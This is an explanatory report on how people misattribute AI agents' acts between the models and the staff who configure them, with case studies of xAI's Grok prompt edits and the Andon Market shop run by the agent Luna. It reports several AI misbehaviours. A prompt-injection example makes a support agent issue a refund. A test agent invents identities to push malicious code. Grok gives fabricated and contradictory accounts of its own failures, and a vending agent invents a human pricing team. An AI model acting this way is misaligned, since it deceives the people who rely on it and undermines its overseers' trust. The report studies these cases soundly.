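# Misattributing agency between AI agents and the humans who configure them

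## How an AI agent's behaviour is set, and how its authorship is mistaken

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools and memory so that it can carry out tasks in several steps without a person directing each one. Shops use agents to answer complaints and pay refunds, and individuals run them at home to sort email or post online. Many of an agent's acts are its own decisions, but others follow from a sentence an employee typed into its instructions an hour before, or from an approval a supervisor clicked without reading. People dealing with the agent see all of these acts as its own decisions. Attribution, which means assigning an act or decision to the person or system that produced it, therefore depends on facts that outsiders rarely have.

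The developer is the company that trains the underlying model. The deployer is the firm or person that puts an agent to use and can change its set-up. An individual who runs an agent is its operator. Configuration is everything a deployer can set without retraining the model: the system prompt, persona file, tools, permissions, memory and schedule.

### What determines an agent's acts

Training, configuration, and the people who send messages or approve actions all affect what an agent does. These influences differ in how fast they can change and in who would notice a change.

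| Layer | Who can change it | How quickly | Customer's view | Regulator's view | View of a manager who was not told |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Developer | With each new model version | At most a version name | Whatever the developer publishes or hands over | A notice of the new version |
| System prompt | Developer and deployer, each for its own part | Minutes | None, as a rule | Old and new text, if the firm kept both | An edit log, if one exists |
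| Persona file | Operator, staff, sometimes the agent | Minutes | None | Dated copies, if the firm kept them | The file, on opening it |
| Memory | The agent as it works, or anyone with file access | Continuously | None | Dated copies, if the firm kept them | The file, on opening it |
| Tools and permissions | Deployer | Minutes | Only what the agent can or cannot do | Settings and access logs | Settings and access logs |
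| Live messages from staff | Anyone with access to the channel | At once | Usually none | Transcripts, if complete | Transcripts, if complete |
| Human approval | The person whose consent the system requires | At the moment of the act | Rarely any | An approval log | An approval log |

Training sets the model's general dispositions. Anthropic trains its Claude models on a long document about values and conduct that it calls a constitution. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) put its length at over 35,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), more than ten times the length of Claude Opus 4.5's published system prompt. In it, Anthropic names three "principals" whom the model serves: Anthropic itself, the businesses that build on its interface, and end users. Training therefore partly determines how much weight an agent gives to different people's instructions.

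The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the model receives before any user's message and that the user normally does not see. It often has more than one author. *Position is Power* (2025) describes the usual hierarchy, in which the developer's instructions take precedence over the deployer's and both can override the user's. Neumann, Sargeant and Singh (2026), in *Prompt Governance?*, call the result a "prompt stack" and point out that its authors cannot see all of one another's text. Most developers keep their prompts confidential. *Prompt Governance?* also reviews 287 studies and finds conflicting evidence on how reliably models follow such instructions, so even a regulator with the full text would know what the authors intended but would still have to test what the agent did.

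Published system prompts can leave out most of a model's instructions. Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis (2026), in *Configuration, Not Conscience*, compared five system prompts that Anthropic publishes with leaked versions for the same models. The published prompts averaged 3,080 words and the leaked ones 20,215. Most of the leaked text covers tools and procedures. Nobody has verified the leaked files, but in four of the five pairs the leaked version contained at least 76% of the published version's five-word sequences. If the leaked files are genuine, someone who reads only the published prompt sees about 15% of the instructions.

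Editing a system prompt requires no retraining or new code. Neumann, Pi and Singh (2026), in *Who Controls the Conversation?*, give the example of xAI, which changed its chatbot Grok's instructions several times within a week. They warn that users may attribute behaviour to the model when a system prompt caused it. Of the 109 people they surveyed, 11.9% did not know that system prompts exist and a further 45% only suspected it. The respondents rated their knowledge of AI at 62 out of 100 on average, and a shop's customers may well know less.

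Some agent software uses a persona file, a text file that describes the agent's character and that people, and sometimes the agent, can edit. In OpenClaw, an open-source program for running agents on one's own machine, this file is SOUL.md. It covers "persona, boundaries, tone", while a separate file, AGENTS.md, holds operating instructions. According to the *System prompt* page of OpenClaw's documentation, the program inserts these files into the model's context on every turn. The file on disk may differ from what the model received, because OpenClaw by default truncates any file longer than 12,000 characters, and a hook (a small piece of added code) can replace SOUL.md with another persona.

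The agent writes part of this material. *OpenClaw AI Agents*, by Bau Lab, a research group that runs several of these agents, describes them installing tools, fixing bugs and documenting what they learn. OpenClaw inserts a long-term memory file into the agent's context on every turn, so a note the agent saved in March can influence a decision in June with no human edit in between.

Tools and permissions set the outer limits of what an agent can do. OpenClaw's documentation describes the safety wording in the agent's prompt as "advisory" and directs operators to tool restrictions, approvals and sandboxing (confining the agent to a closed-off part of the machine) for enforcement. Operators can switch off all three. The agent can change much of its own configuration through a built-in tool, but the tool blocks changes to the settings that govern command approval.

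Staff can also intervene by message while the agent works, and the apparent sender affects how the agent responds. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) cites an experiment by Chen and colleagues that gave models identical wrong claims labelled as coming from different sources. The models openly corrected a claim 23 to 93 percentage points more often when it appeared to come from a user, a tool or memory than when it appeared as their own earlier thought.

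Human approval before an act can be weak evidence of a human decision, even though it looks like the clearest sign of one. People tend to trust an automated system's output, or its lack of an alert, over other evidence, which is known as automation bias. *Agents Aren't Agents*, a paper on the law of agency, adds that providers can require users to approve what an agent has done and so recast a harmful outcome as the user's own choice. Such a user risks becoming what the researcher Madeleine Elish calls a moral crumple zone, a person who takes the blame for the failure of an automated system they had little control over.

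### Two errors and three questions

Overstated autonomy is the error of mistaking a human's decision for the agent's own, and understated autonomy is the reverse. In the summer of 2026, *'Going rogue'* (Ahmed, 2026), an article in Fortune, argued that talk of rogue models suits the companies that build them. It quoted the neuroscientist Anil Seth, who said of an incident with Anthropic's models that the agents "were just doing exactly what human beings told them to do". The article also reported that, in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, an agent had invented online identities to press a software maintainer into accepting malicious code. The institute said that such behaviour had appeared "without specific prompting", so applying Seth's description to that case would understate the agent's autonomy.

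An agent's act often has several authors, so attributing it entirely to the agent or entirely to the person who configured it is often wrong. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes a customer-support agent that receives a message with a hidden command to ignore its rules and issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the payment, and writes a confirmation. A stranger wrote the command, and the model followed it. If the deployer had allowed refunds without approval, that choice would also have contributed.

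What caused an act, who is to blame for it and who is liable for it are separate questions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* draws on the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who distinguished causal responsibility from liability, and on Joel Feinberg, who held that a person is at fault for a harm only if they caused it and also made harm of that kind inappropriately likely, on purpose or through negligence. It warns that once people have blamed the computer, they tend to stop looking for human factors.

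Unlike causation, blame depends on what a person knew. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) defines actual causation separately, then defines blameworthiness and intention relative to what a person believed at the time (formally, a probability distribution over possible causal models) and what outcomes the person valued. Two employees could make the same edit with the same effect and deserve different degrees of blame because only one had reason to expect the harm.

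Luciano Floridi's *Faultless responsibility* instead proposes that when an act arises from many small contributions by people and programs, everyone whose contribution was causally relevant should by default bear full moral responsibility, whatever they intended. That default can be overridden. The approach is attractive where designer, deployer, client and user can each blame another, as the researcher Kate Crawford complains in Ahmed's article. Its drawback is that a developer whose model merely followed a deployer's instruction is, by default, as responsible as the person who wrote the instruction.

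Liability is legal responsibility. A firm can be liable even if nobody in it was at fault. Liability may rest on legal attribution, which means treating an act as a particular person's or firm's for legal purposes. For example, a court can treat a refusal as the shop's act without deciding whether an employee or the model produced it.

### The replay test

Reading a transcript is a poor way to establish cause. Shah reports that on one benchmark, language models asked to identify the step responsible for a failed run were right about 14% of the time at best. Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that a label applied to a finished transcript cannot, in principle, separate a cause from something that merely accompanied the failure. Both papers recommend changing one thing and running the agent again. The replay test applies this to instructions by running the same model on the same inputs with the old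 and the new instructions, to measure what an edit changed.

In Shah's notation, the agent draws each action *a* from a policy π given a state *s*, written *a* ~ π(· | *s*), where *s* includes the system prompt, the tool descriptions and the message history. Because the draw is partly random, a single rerun with edited instructions proves little about the edit's effect, which has to be measured by comparing probabilities. For a refund agent, the effect is P(refund | old instructions) − P(refund | new instructions), with the rest of the starting state unchanged.

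In an invented example, a shop's agent grants 90 of 100 test refund requests. Staff then add a line to the system prompt telling it not to offer refunds unless asked twice, and it grants 15 of the same 100 requests. The model version, tools, memory and permissions stay the same, so the edit accounts for the fall, and its estimated effect is 0.90 − 0.15 = 0.75. If the results are independent draws, the standard error is √(0.90 × 0.10/100 + 0.15 × 0.85/100), or about 0.047. This gives a 95% interval of roughly 66 to 84 fewer grants per 100 requests, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

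The staff did not author every refusal. The agent had refused 10 requests under the old instructions, so at least 75 of its 85 later refusals, and possibly all of them, were of requests it had previously granted. The model also had to decide what counts as asking twice.

A customer who asks once and is politely refused sees none of this. She may conclude that the agent judged her claim and rejected it, which overstates its autonomy. A regulator with complaints and transcripts can see that refusals rose on a certain date, but without dated copies of the prompt it cannot tell whether the cause was a cost-saving measure, a careless edit or a change of model. *Agents Aren't Agents* similarly argues that, without logs, negligence, recklessness and a calculated trade-off can look the same from outside. The manager whom nobody told sees refund costs drop and may mistake a colleague's decision for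 the agent's, either crediting the agent with better judgement or reporting a fault to the developer.

The replay result would correct all of them about the cause. It would not show whether the employee who typed the line was following orders or whether the shop owes the customer money. A replay can also clear people of blame. If the developer had replaced the model that same week, and the new line had reduced grants only from 90 to 85 when tested on the old model, blaming the staff for the whole fall would have been a case of understated autonomy.

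### Where the test falls short

Results vary between runs even at temperature 0, where a model always picks the most likely next token, as Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) ran six models ten times on each of 19 tasks at temperature 1.0. On a scale where 1 means identical, the order in which agents used tools scored 0.87 across repeats, and the details they filled in, such as dates and search terms, scored 0.69. Total scores can vary much less than results on individual tasks. In *MemCode* (2026), six repeats of a 1,540-question test differed by at most 13 correct answers. In *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (2026), between 7% and 22% of individual tasks, depending on the model, switched between pass and fail over three runs.

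Configuration can easily outweigh this noise. *Benchmarking AI Agents for Hardware Design Automation via MCP Tool Calling* (2026) varied the system prompt, tool descriptions and history available to each model. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, averaged 0.495 on one measure with its best configuration and 0.034 with its worst, with standard deviations between runs of 0.033 and 0.109. A fall of 75 in 100 is large enough for the invented shop to rely on. But to explain why one customer was refused, the shop would have to repeat her request many times under each version of the prompt.

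Missing records are a more basic obstacle. A shop that overwrote its old prompt cannot run the comparison, and a record that looks complete may still omit something that matters. Pakhomov and Nijkamp restored identical snapshots of a simulated environment in which tools failed at random, with no language model involved. The restored copies agreed with one another in all 24 states tested. But they departed from the original run in 9 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time, because the snapshots lacked the position of the random-number generator. Once the researchers saved that too, every copy matched the original run. Replays may therefore match one another and still differ from the original event. They also need simulated tools, because real ones would issue the shop's refunds again.

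If the developer has retired the model version that dealt with the customer, the deployer can test only how a successor behaves. Pakhomov and Nijkamp warn that exact replay may be impossible even for a current model if it runs on the developer's servers. Shah found that exact replay did work for a model that ran locally, handled one request at a time and used a fixed random seed, which gives deployers that keep their own copy an advantage.

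Edits can also interact with other layers. Suppose the invented shop's agent had earlier saved a note in memory that management was worried about refund costs. The agent grants 90 requests with neither the note nor the new line, 90 with the note alone, 60 with the line alone, and 15 with both. The edit therefore reduces approvals by 75 in a replay that includes the note and by 30 in a replay from a clean copy. Both figures are correct for the conditions tested. For interacting steps within a run, Shah uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that averages each factor's contribution over every order in which the factors could be added. The same calculation works for layers. It attributes (30 + 75)/2 = 52.5 of the lost approvals to the line and (0 + 45)/2 = 22.5 to the note, for a total of 75. Staff wrote the line and the agent wrote the note, so an account that names only one of them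 misattributes those refusals.

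## Grok: staff changes to a public chatbot's instructions

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, is a real counterpart to the invented shop. Several times in 2025, its answers changed abruptly after someone edited its system prompt, and each change looked to users like Grok's own opinion. On the social network X, which Musk also owns, Grok does less than most agents. Users tag its account in a post and it replies publicly, often in under 450 characters (Czopek, 2025, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*). It can search the web and X before it answers. xAI trains the model and deploys it on X, so it could not blame an outside deployer. The dispute was over which employee, or which layer of the system, had produced the answers.

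### Two edits that xAI disowned

In February 2025, X users asked Grok who spread the most misinformation and asked to see its "thought process". Grok's response included an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, confirmed that the instruction was real. *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) reports that he said Musk was not involved and that an employee had added the instruction "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation", believing it would help. He also said the employee had come from OpenAI and had not "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet". xAI removed the instruction once users pointed it out.

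Babuschkin blamed one unnamed person and not the model. He also effectively admitted that a single employee could change what Grok told the public about the company's owner without anyone else's approval.

Removing the line did not clearly bring back the old answers. When Fortune questioned Grok that month, it still replied that Musk "amplifies disinformation". The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reports that by April Grok no longer named Musk and Trump as major sources of disinformation, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. The Decoder suspected that xAI was also fine-tuning the model or adjusting its output probabilities. When someone called for openness about such controls, Babuschkin replied, "Good point". Without a replay of the earlier runs, nobody outside xAI could tell whether the change came from retraining, an undisclosed prompt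 edit or ordinary variation between runs.

On 14 May 2025 Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into replies on unrelated subjects, including a baseball player's salary and the renaming of HBO's streaming service. Aric Toler, a New York Times reporter, documented the pattern that day, and CNBC reproduced it. xAI later said that someone had made "an unauthorized modification" to Grok's prompt on X at about 3:15 am Pacific time that directed it to give "a specific response on a political topic". Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* adds that this person got around xAI's review process.

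xAI disclosed less about this edit than about the one in February. It gave no name and no motive, and it described the instruction without quoting it. CNN asked whether the company had suspended or dismissed the employee and received no answer. The closest thing to the original wording is Grok's own output. Futurism's *AI Teen Rebellion* quotes a reply in which Grok described itself as "instructed to accept white genocide as real".

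The evidence that a person caused these answers is still strong, since the topic appeared overnight in unrelated replies and xAI confirmed the edit. But the model may have extended the instruction. On 15 May Grok cast doubt on the figure of six million Jews killed in the Holocaust, which it attributed to "mainstream" sources. The Decoder described this as a possible side effect of the edited prompt, which reportedly told Grok to be sceptical of mainstream narratives in general. xAI did not say whether the edit and the Holocaust answer were connected. If they were, the model applied an employee's instruction to a subject the employee may never have considered.

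### An announced update and some forgotten lines

The July incident began with a change that xAI never disowned. In June, a user complained about a reply describing right-wing violence as more deadly. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*, Musk accused the chatbot of "parroting legacy media" and promised a fix. On 4 July he announced that xAI had "improved @Grok significantly". That weekend, xAI told Grok to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims if it could substantiate them.

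xAI was by then publishing its prompts, so outsiders could read the new lines almost at once. Lucas Hansen, a programmer and co-founder of the nonprofit CivAI, traced a rightward turn in Grok's answers to them within days. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*, reports Hansen's analysis but found it unclear whether Musk was driving the changes.

On 8 July Grok posted antisemitic remarks, recommended Hitler to deal with "anti-white hate" and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI suspended its replies that evening. The next day Musk wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", blaming both the model and the users who exploited it. In an apology late on 11 July, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), xAI blamed an update to "an upstream code path". The update had brought a set of deprecated instructions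 back into use at about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July, and they stayed live for 16 hours. xAI held these instructions responsible rather than the underlying language model.

To find the cause, xAI's staff ran "multiple ablations", removing parts of the instructions and comparing the results. They identified three instructions to Grok as responsible: to "tell it like it is" without fear of offending the politically correct, to match the tone and context of the post it was answering, and to "reply to the post just like a human, keep it engaging". xAI said that these lines led Grok to reinforce whatever users had already written in a thread, including hate speech.

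The timing supports xAI's account. The "politically incorrect" line had been live for a day or so before the old instructions were added, and the worst posts came after that. But both sets of instructions were in force on 8 July, and they may have interacted, as the new line and the saved note did in the shop example. xAI's explanation doesn't include a test of the old instructions without the "politically incorrect" line. An ablation also can't rule out the model as a cause, because it changes only the instructions. An instruction to match the tone of a thread produces praise of Hitler only if the model is disposed to go that far.

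xAI then changed course more than once. The Decoder's summary of the Times analysis has it withdrawing the "politically incorrect" permission after the posts, telling Grok on 11 July to "not blindly trust secondary sources like the mainstream media", and restoring an earlier prompt with the permission on 15 July. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*, however, found the permission already present in the prompts that xAI issued around the time of its apology. xAI kept separate prompts for its chat assistant and its X bot, which may explain the discrepancy.

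That same month the next model, Grok 4, looked up Musk's posts before answering some contested questions, although no published instruction called for this. In a test reported by the news agency AFP, in an article on SpaceDaily, Grok reviewed his posts before giving a one-word answer on the conflict between Israel and Palestine. xAI explained that the model reasoned that it had no opinions as an AI, then searched for what xAI or Musk had said to align itself with the company. Willison (2025) found that xAI's published changes addressed the problem with a new line requiring answers to come from "independent analysis". According to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025), xAI also said that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works".

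After the earlier incidents, many observers would have suspected a secret instruction from Musk. If xAI's explanation is right, that suspicion understates the model's autonomy, although xAI's training produced the disposition. However, eWeek's *Elon Musk's AI Chatbot Struggles to Provide Neutral Political Answers* (2025) mentions a July instruction to give Musk's posts extra weight. This is weak evidence, because the article also wrongly says xAI blamed the July posts on a rogue employee, and The Decoder's reading of the prompts contradicts the claim about extra weight.

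### The New York Times replay

In September 2025 the New York Times published the fullest outside test of what these edits did. Its reporters put 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, to Grok through xAI's API, which lets other software query the model. With the questions, they supplied the system prompts that xAI had used on different dates. According to eWeek, they collected thousands of responses, enough to cover each question several times under each prompt and average out some of the variation between runs.

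| Date of prompt | xAI's most recent change | What Grok answered |
|---|---|---|
| 16 May | Restored the earlier prompt after the "white genocide" edit | Would not say whether left or right had been more violent since 2016 "without neutral statistics" |
| 6 July | Permitted "politically incorrect" claims | "The left has been associated with more violent incidents" |
| 8 July | Withdrew that permission after the antisemitic posts | The number of genders is "potentially infinite" |
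| 11 July | Told Grok to be more independent and to distrust mainstream media | That idea is "subjective fluff", and there are two |

By 11 July the updates had moved answers to the right on more than half of the questions, particularly those about government and the economy. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, according to the passage FlowingData quotes from the Times. That is at least 21 questions to the right and about 14 to the left, leaving six or so unchanged. heise online's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk's recent "corrections"* also notes a sharp move to the left immediately after the antisemitic posts, a move xAI reversed within days.

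The reporters also tested "Unprompted Grok", a version for businesses that runs without the editorial instructions. Its answers were much more neutral than the public version's and resembled those of ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, although the Times also cited studies in which those two chatbots lean left. The Decoder concluded that the public Grok's slant came from deliberate editorial choices.

The results are good evidence that the prompt caused much of the slant. They are also evidence that xAI's staff did not control the outcome. If staff meant the July edits to make the answers more conservative, as Musk's complaints suggest, a third of the answers moved in the opposite direction. The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati told the Times, "It's not that easy to control." Staff wrote the edits, but the model's training helped determine how each edit affected the answer to a question about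 abortion.

The best evidence of whether the choices were deliberate, and whose they were, is the order of events. When Grok named misinformation as the biggest threat to Western civilisation, Musk called this an "idiotic response" and promised to correct it. By the next morning, Grok's answer was low fertility, one of Musk's regular themes. This suggests that employees were acting on his complaints, but it does not establish who typed the change or whether he ordered it.

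If the reporters ran every prompt on the same model, as a replay test requires, their test also left out the effects of changes to the model, including retraining. xAI replaced Grok 3 with Grok 4 on 9 July, in the middle of the period. In June, Musk had asked X users for "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true" statements to use in training. The replies users saw in July could therefore differ from those the old prompts produced in a later test.

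Later work confirms that Grok's behaviour depends on the version. For *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda (2026) ran 7,500 conversations with six AI systems, in which scripted users revealed a randomly assigned political identity before asking a political question. Grok 3 adjusted its answers on abortion to suit both conservative and liberal users, while Grok 4.3 did so only for conservatives. Timoneda warns that outsiders usually cannot tell whether training, a system prompt or a filter produced such behaviour, because developers disclose only part of the process.

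A survey also doesn't reproduce a conversation on X. The instructions that xAI blamed for the antisemitic posts made Grok echo the thread it was replying to, and the 41 separate questions in the Times test contain no thread to echo. The test therefore measures Grok's general political slant and does little to explain the posts of 8 July.

### Why Grok's "rogue employee" is weak evidence

Users and reporters often asked Grok itself what had happened. Its best-known explanation appeared on 16 May 2025, under xAI's statement about the South Africa edit. Grok wrote that "some rogue employee at xAI tweaked my prompts without permission on May 14" and that it had only been "following the script". NDTV (2025) attributed the phrase "rogue employee" to xAI. In the passages that NDTV and Engadget quote, however, xAI wrote only of an "unauthorized modification", and Grok embellished this by adding the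 rogue employee.

A language model composes such an explanation the way it composes any other answer, from its training, its instructions, the conversation and any search results. None of these would normally include a record of who edited the prompt. Grok's reply repeated the date, the lack of permission and the planned remedies from the statement above it, so it doesn't independently confirm xAI's account. When a user hinted that Musk was the culprit, Grok called this unlikely, saying he was busy running his companies, and offered "some overzealous coder" as a guess, which a reader could easily mistake for inside knowledge.

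Grok's explanations also contradicted one another. That same week it told some users that it had instructions to treat "white genocide" as real, but when CNBC asked whether xAI had programmed it to promote the idea, it said no. On the evening of 8 July it attributed its antisemitic posts to "an earlier model iteration", and after xAI's apology it attributed them to a bug in old code. In AFP's test it denied having instructions to consult Musk's opinions, which agrees with xAI's account. But Grok's denials are weak evidence, because it had also denied the May instruction, which did exist.

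xAI ran into the same difficulty. Grok 4 has no surname, and when users asked for one it searched the internet, found posts about "MechaHitler" and gave that as its name. The company added an instruction that web and X sources "cannot be trusted" on questions about Grok's identity, behaviour or preferences. This removes one source of error without giving the model any knowledge of its own history.

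Grok's output is better evidence of what its current instructions contain, because the model can copy them from its context. It did so in February, and Babuschkin confirmed that the text was genuine. But a copied prompt still needs checking. Willison's *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* examines text that a more expensive version of Grok had produced as its instructions. The text might have been that version's own prompt or the ordinary Grok 4 prompt retrieved by a search, and Willison judged it impossible to be sure which.

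News organisations have nonetheless kept publishing these explanations. When Grok began repeating arguments against mainstream climate science, a reporter asked it why. Scientific American's *Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot Has Started Reciting Climate Denial Talking Points* includes its answer that xAI had tried to make it "politically neutral". The answer is plausible, but Grok could have assembled it from news coverage.

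Quoting Grok about its own failures does more harm when the company is silent. *Grok Can't Apologize. Grok Isn't Sentient*, a January 2026 essay in the newsletter The Present Age, examines coverage of Grok's sexualised images of women and children. Reuters, CNBC and Newsweek ran headlines saying that Grok had admitted lapses or apologised. Users had prompted those words, while xAI's only reply to Reuters was an automatic message, "Legacy Media Lies". The essay argues that such headlines let the people who built the product avoid answering for it. It rests partly on the claim that Grok is not sentient, but the argument holds without that claim, because even a conscious chatbot could not speak for xAI without xAI's authorisation. In August 2026, International Business Times UK again used Grok's own explanation of a fault in a headline, *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After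 Falsely Accusing Creator*. Prompt injection means hiding instructions in text the model reads, so this explanation blames an outsider.

### What xAI's remedies cover

After the May incident, xAI promised to publish its system prompts on GitHub, where the public could comment on every change. It also promised further checks to stop employees from editing the prompt without review, and a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

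Review addresses the kind of edit that xAI disowned in February and May. It would not stop an edit that the company's leaders want, since they would approve it. A check on prompt edits alone would have missed the July failure, because the deprecated instructions arrived through a code update. As for monitoring, the old instructions were live from about 11 pm until about 3 pm the next day, although xAI says it noticed the bad replies that morning and began investigating immediately.

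Publication had clearer benefits. It let Hansen find the July edit in days and let outside researchers build on the text. *Don't Change My View* (2025), a study of how to detect ideological shifts in language models, used xAI's deployed Grok 4 prompt as its neutral baseline. Researchers who study other companies often have to rely on leaks. *AISPA* (2026), an audit of system prompts in AI products, drew on leaked and community-disclosed texts. It compared several copies of each prompt, but it acknowledges that companies may have changed the prompts since and that the collection may over-represent products whose prompts are easy to extract.

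xAI was also more open than most of its competitors. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025), a comparison of developers from November of that year, found that xAI regularly released the full prompts for its Grok products. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published none for their most advanced systems. Anthropic published the prompts for its Claude chat products and had committed to logging changes, but this did not extend to its API. All of this was voluntary, whatever European Union rules may require on disclosure and record-keeping. Neumann and colleagues observe that such disclosure sometimes follows public pressure, as it did at xAI.

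The published history, however, contains only the prompts that the company chose to upload. Willison searched it for the sentence about offending "people who are politically correct", one of the lines xAI had blamed for the July posts, and did not find it. Anyone rerunning the prompts from that history would therefore have left that sentence out. He called the company's manual publication process "clearly not adequate" and urged xAI to update the repository automatically whenever a new prompt goes live.

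Some of Grok's instructions became public by accident. 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* reported that Grok's website was exposing the prompts for several characters, one of which was instructed to convince users that "a secret global cabal" controls the world. Grok's training data and filters remain hidden. Even a complete prompt history would show what changed and when, but not necessarily who asked for the change.

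xAI's case is that openness and quick reversal are enough. Babuschkin put it most directly in February: users had spotted a bad line, the company had removed it, and "the system is working as it should". In a post that he later deleted, he wrote that xAI left its prompts unprotected because users should be able to see what it was asking of Grok. In July the company removed the old code, rebuilt the system around it, published the new prompt and named the lines at fault, which is more than most developers have disclosed after a failure. The Times results also support part of this case, since an edit that changes answers within hours can be undone just as fast.

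Critics reply that this worked only because the failures were so conspicuous. A line that tilts Grok's answers on taxation could last for months, even though one that makes it talk about South Africa under a photograph of a dog will not last a day. The Decoder objects that nobody outside xAI can check how the company controls the model, because its training data and alignment methods are undisclosed. Neumann and colleagues warn more generally that treating prompts as reliable controls can give regulators a "false sense of control". The critics' best evidence is the softened answers of April 2025, which by xAI's account came with no change to the prompt. Rollback also does nothing for people who have already read and believed the replies.

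Publishing system prompts helps most against careless or unauthorised edits to the prompts a company has published. If the company sets a policy deliberately, outsiders can cite the published prompt as evidence but can't stop the policy. Publication doesn't help them if the company changes the chatbot's behaviour by retraining the model.

Publishing the prompts also helps only while the company keeps doing it, and the evidence for 2026 is discouraging. SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, a third-party page that tracks xAI's repository, listed the last change as six months old when the repository was about a year old, and rated its responsiveness as "Inactive". That is a single undated snapshot, and xAI may have resumed publishing since. Meanwhile, the company kept releasing products, including Grok 4.6 in August 2026, by which time it was operating as SpaceXAI (Hall, 2026, *SpaceXAI releases Grok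 4.6*). It has also released the source code of Grok Build, a programming tool, including the main system prompt. But Willison found that everything had arrived in a single upload, so outsiders can read the current text but cannot see any earlier edits.

In October 2026 Musk announced that another product, Grok Bot, would use Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and other companies' models, choosing "whatever is most likely to give you the best outcome" (Constantin, 2026, *Grok Bot will use Claude Opus 5.5, Midjourney and Suno, says Musk*). To replay one of its answers, an investigator would need both the prompt and a record of which company's model produced the answer.

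## Andon Market: an AI manager's first dismissal

In August 2026, Andon Labs announced that its AI agent Luna, the manager of a small San Francisco shop called Andon Market, had dismissed a worker. Staff at the lab had told Luna to reconsider the worker, Luna then recommended the dismissal, and people approved it and carried it out. Grok's users had mistaken edits they could not see for the chatbot's own opinions. Andon Labs published what its staff had told Luna, but much of the coverage still credited Luna alone.

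### The shop and its publicity

Andon Labs tests AI agents by having them run real businesses. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* reports that the lab signed a three-year lease and instructed an AI agent, Luna, to run a profitable shop there, with a budget of $100,000, a company card and internet access. The Hustle's *What happens when your AI boss is kinda dumb* puts the rent at $7,500 a month. Luna, which runs on one of Anthropic's Claude models, chose the stock, set prices and opening hours, commissioned a mural and hired the staff. It works through email, a phone line and security cameras. The shop opened in April and by mid-August had made sales but no profit, according to the Malaysian news agency Bernama's (2026) summary of a Business Insider report.

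Luna had real power over the staff. Success, a business magazine, reports that Luna rewrote the employee handbook after camera footage showed a worker checking a phone, and that it set women's pay $2 an hour below that of the man it hired. However, Fortune (2026) reports that the workers are employees of Andon Labs, not Luna, with guaranteed pay and full legal protections. The lab's launch post promised, with the qualifier "For now", that "No one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone".

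The rest of the publicity stressed Luna's independence. Moneywise's *It feels dystopian* notes that a sign in the shop read "First AI run store!!!". blooloop's *Andon Market* quotes the launch post as saying the lab handed the space to Luna to "do whatever it wanted with it". Y Combinator's *Andon Labs*, the company's profile on its investor's website, advertises "Autonomous organizations without humans in the loop".

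In April, a commenter on the forum Hacker News asked for logs separating human decisions from the AI's. Luna replied in *On Running a Real Business*, a post on the shop's website that contained no logs. The post stated that most daily decisions "happen without human input" and that Luna asked "the Board" for help with broken tools or strategic doubts. If the shop failed, it said, the failure would be Luna's and not that of "a team of engineers pulling levers behind a curtain". It also said that Luna could "technically" dismiss staff.

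Such a post is weak evidence of independence, for the same reason that Grok's explanations of its own failures were. An earlier Andon Labs project produced the opposite mistake. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers seven vending machines that agents ran in the offices of AI and technology companies. When a lab employee asked one agent who made sure its prices were fair, it invented a pricing team, named four people and claimed that at least two of them reviewed every change. An outsider who believed this would have thought that a team of people was responsible for prices the agent had set itself.

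The vending-machine report also describes more of the human help than the shop's publicity did. According to the report, the agents made "all business decisions", but none earned a meaningful profit "despite regular intervention from the Andon Labs team". Staff placed orders, restocked machines and handled refunds by hand, and a human reviewer stopped an email in which one agent tried to license algorithms from MIT. At the lab's café in Stockholm, people caught at least one mistake only after the agent had made it. Willison (2026) relays in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* that the agent, Mona, ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove. It then suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven, until the staff pointed out that they would probably explode.

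### From the handbook to the dismissal

Luna wrote the rule that the worker broke. TechFeed, a Japanese site summarising an article in The Decoder, reports that Luna wrote the employee handbook six days before it hired anyone. Under the handbook, three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days would bring a formal written warning, and repeated lateness could lead to dismissal.

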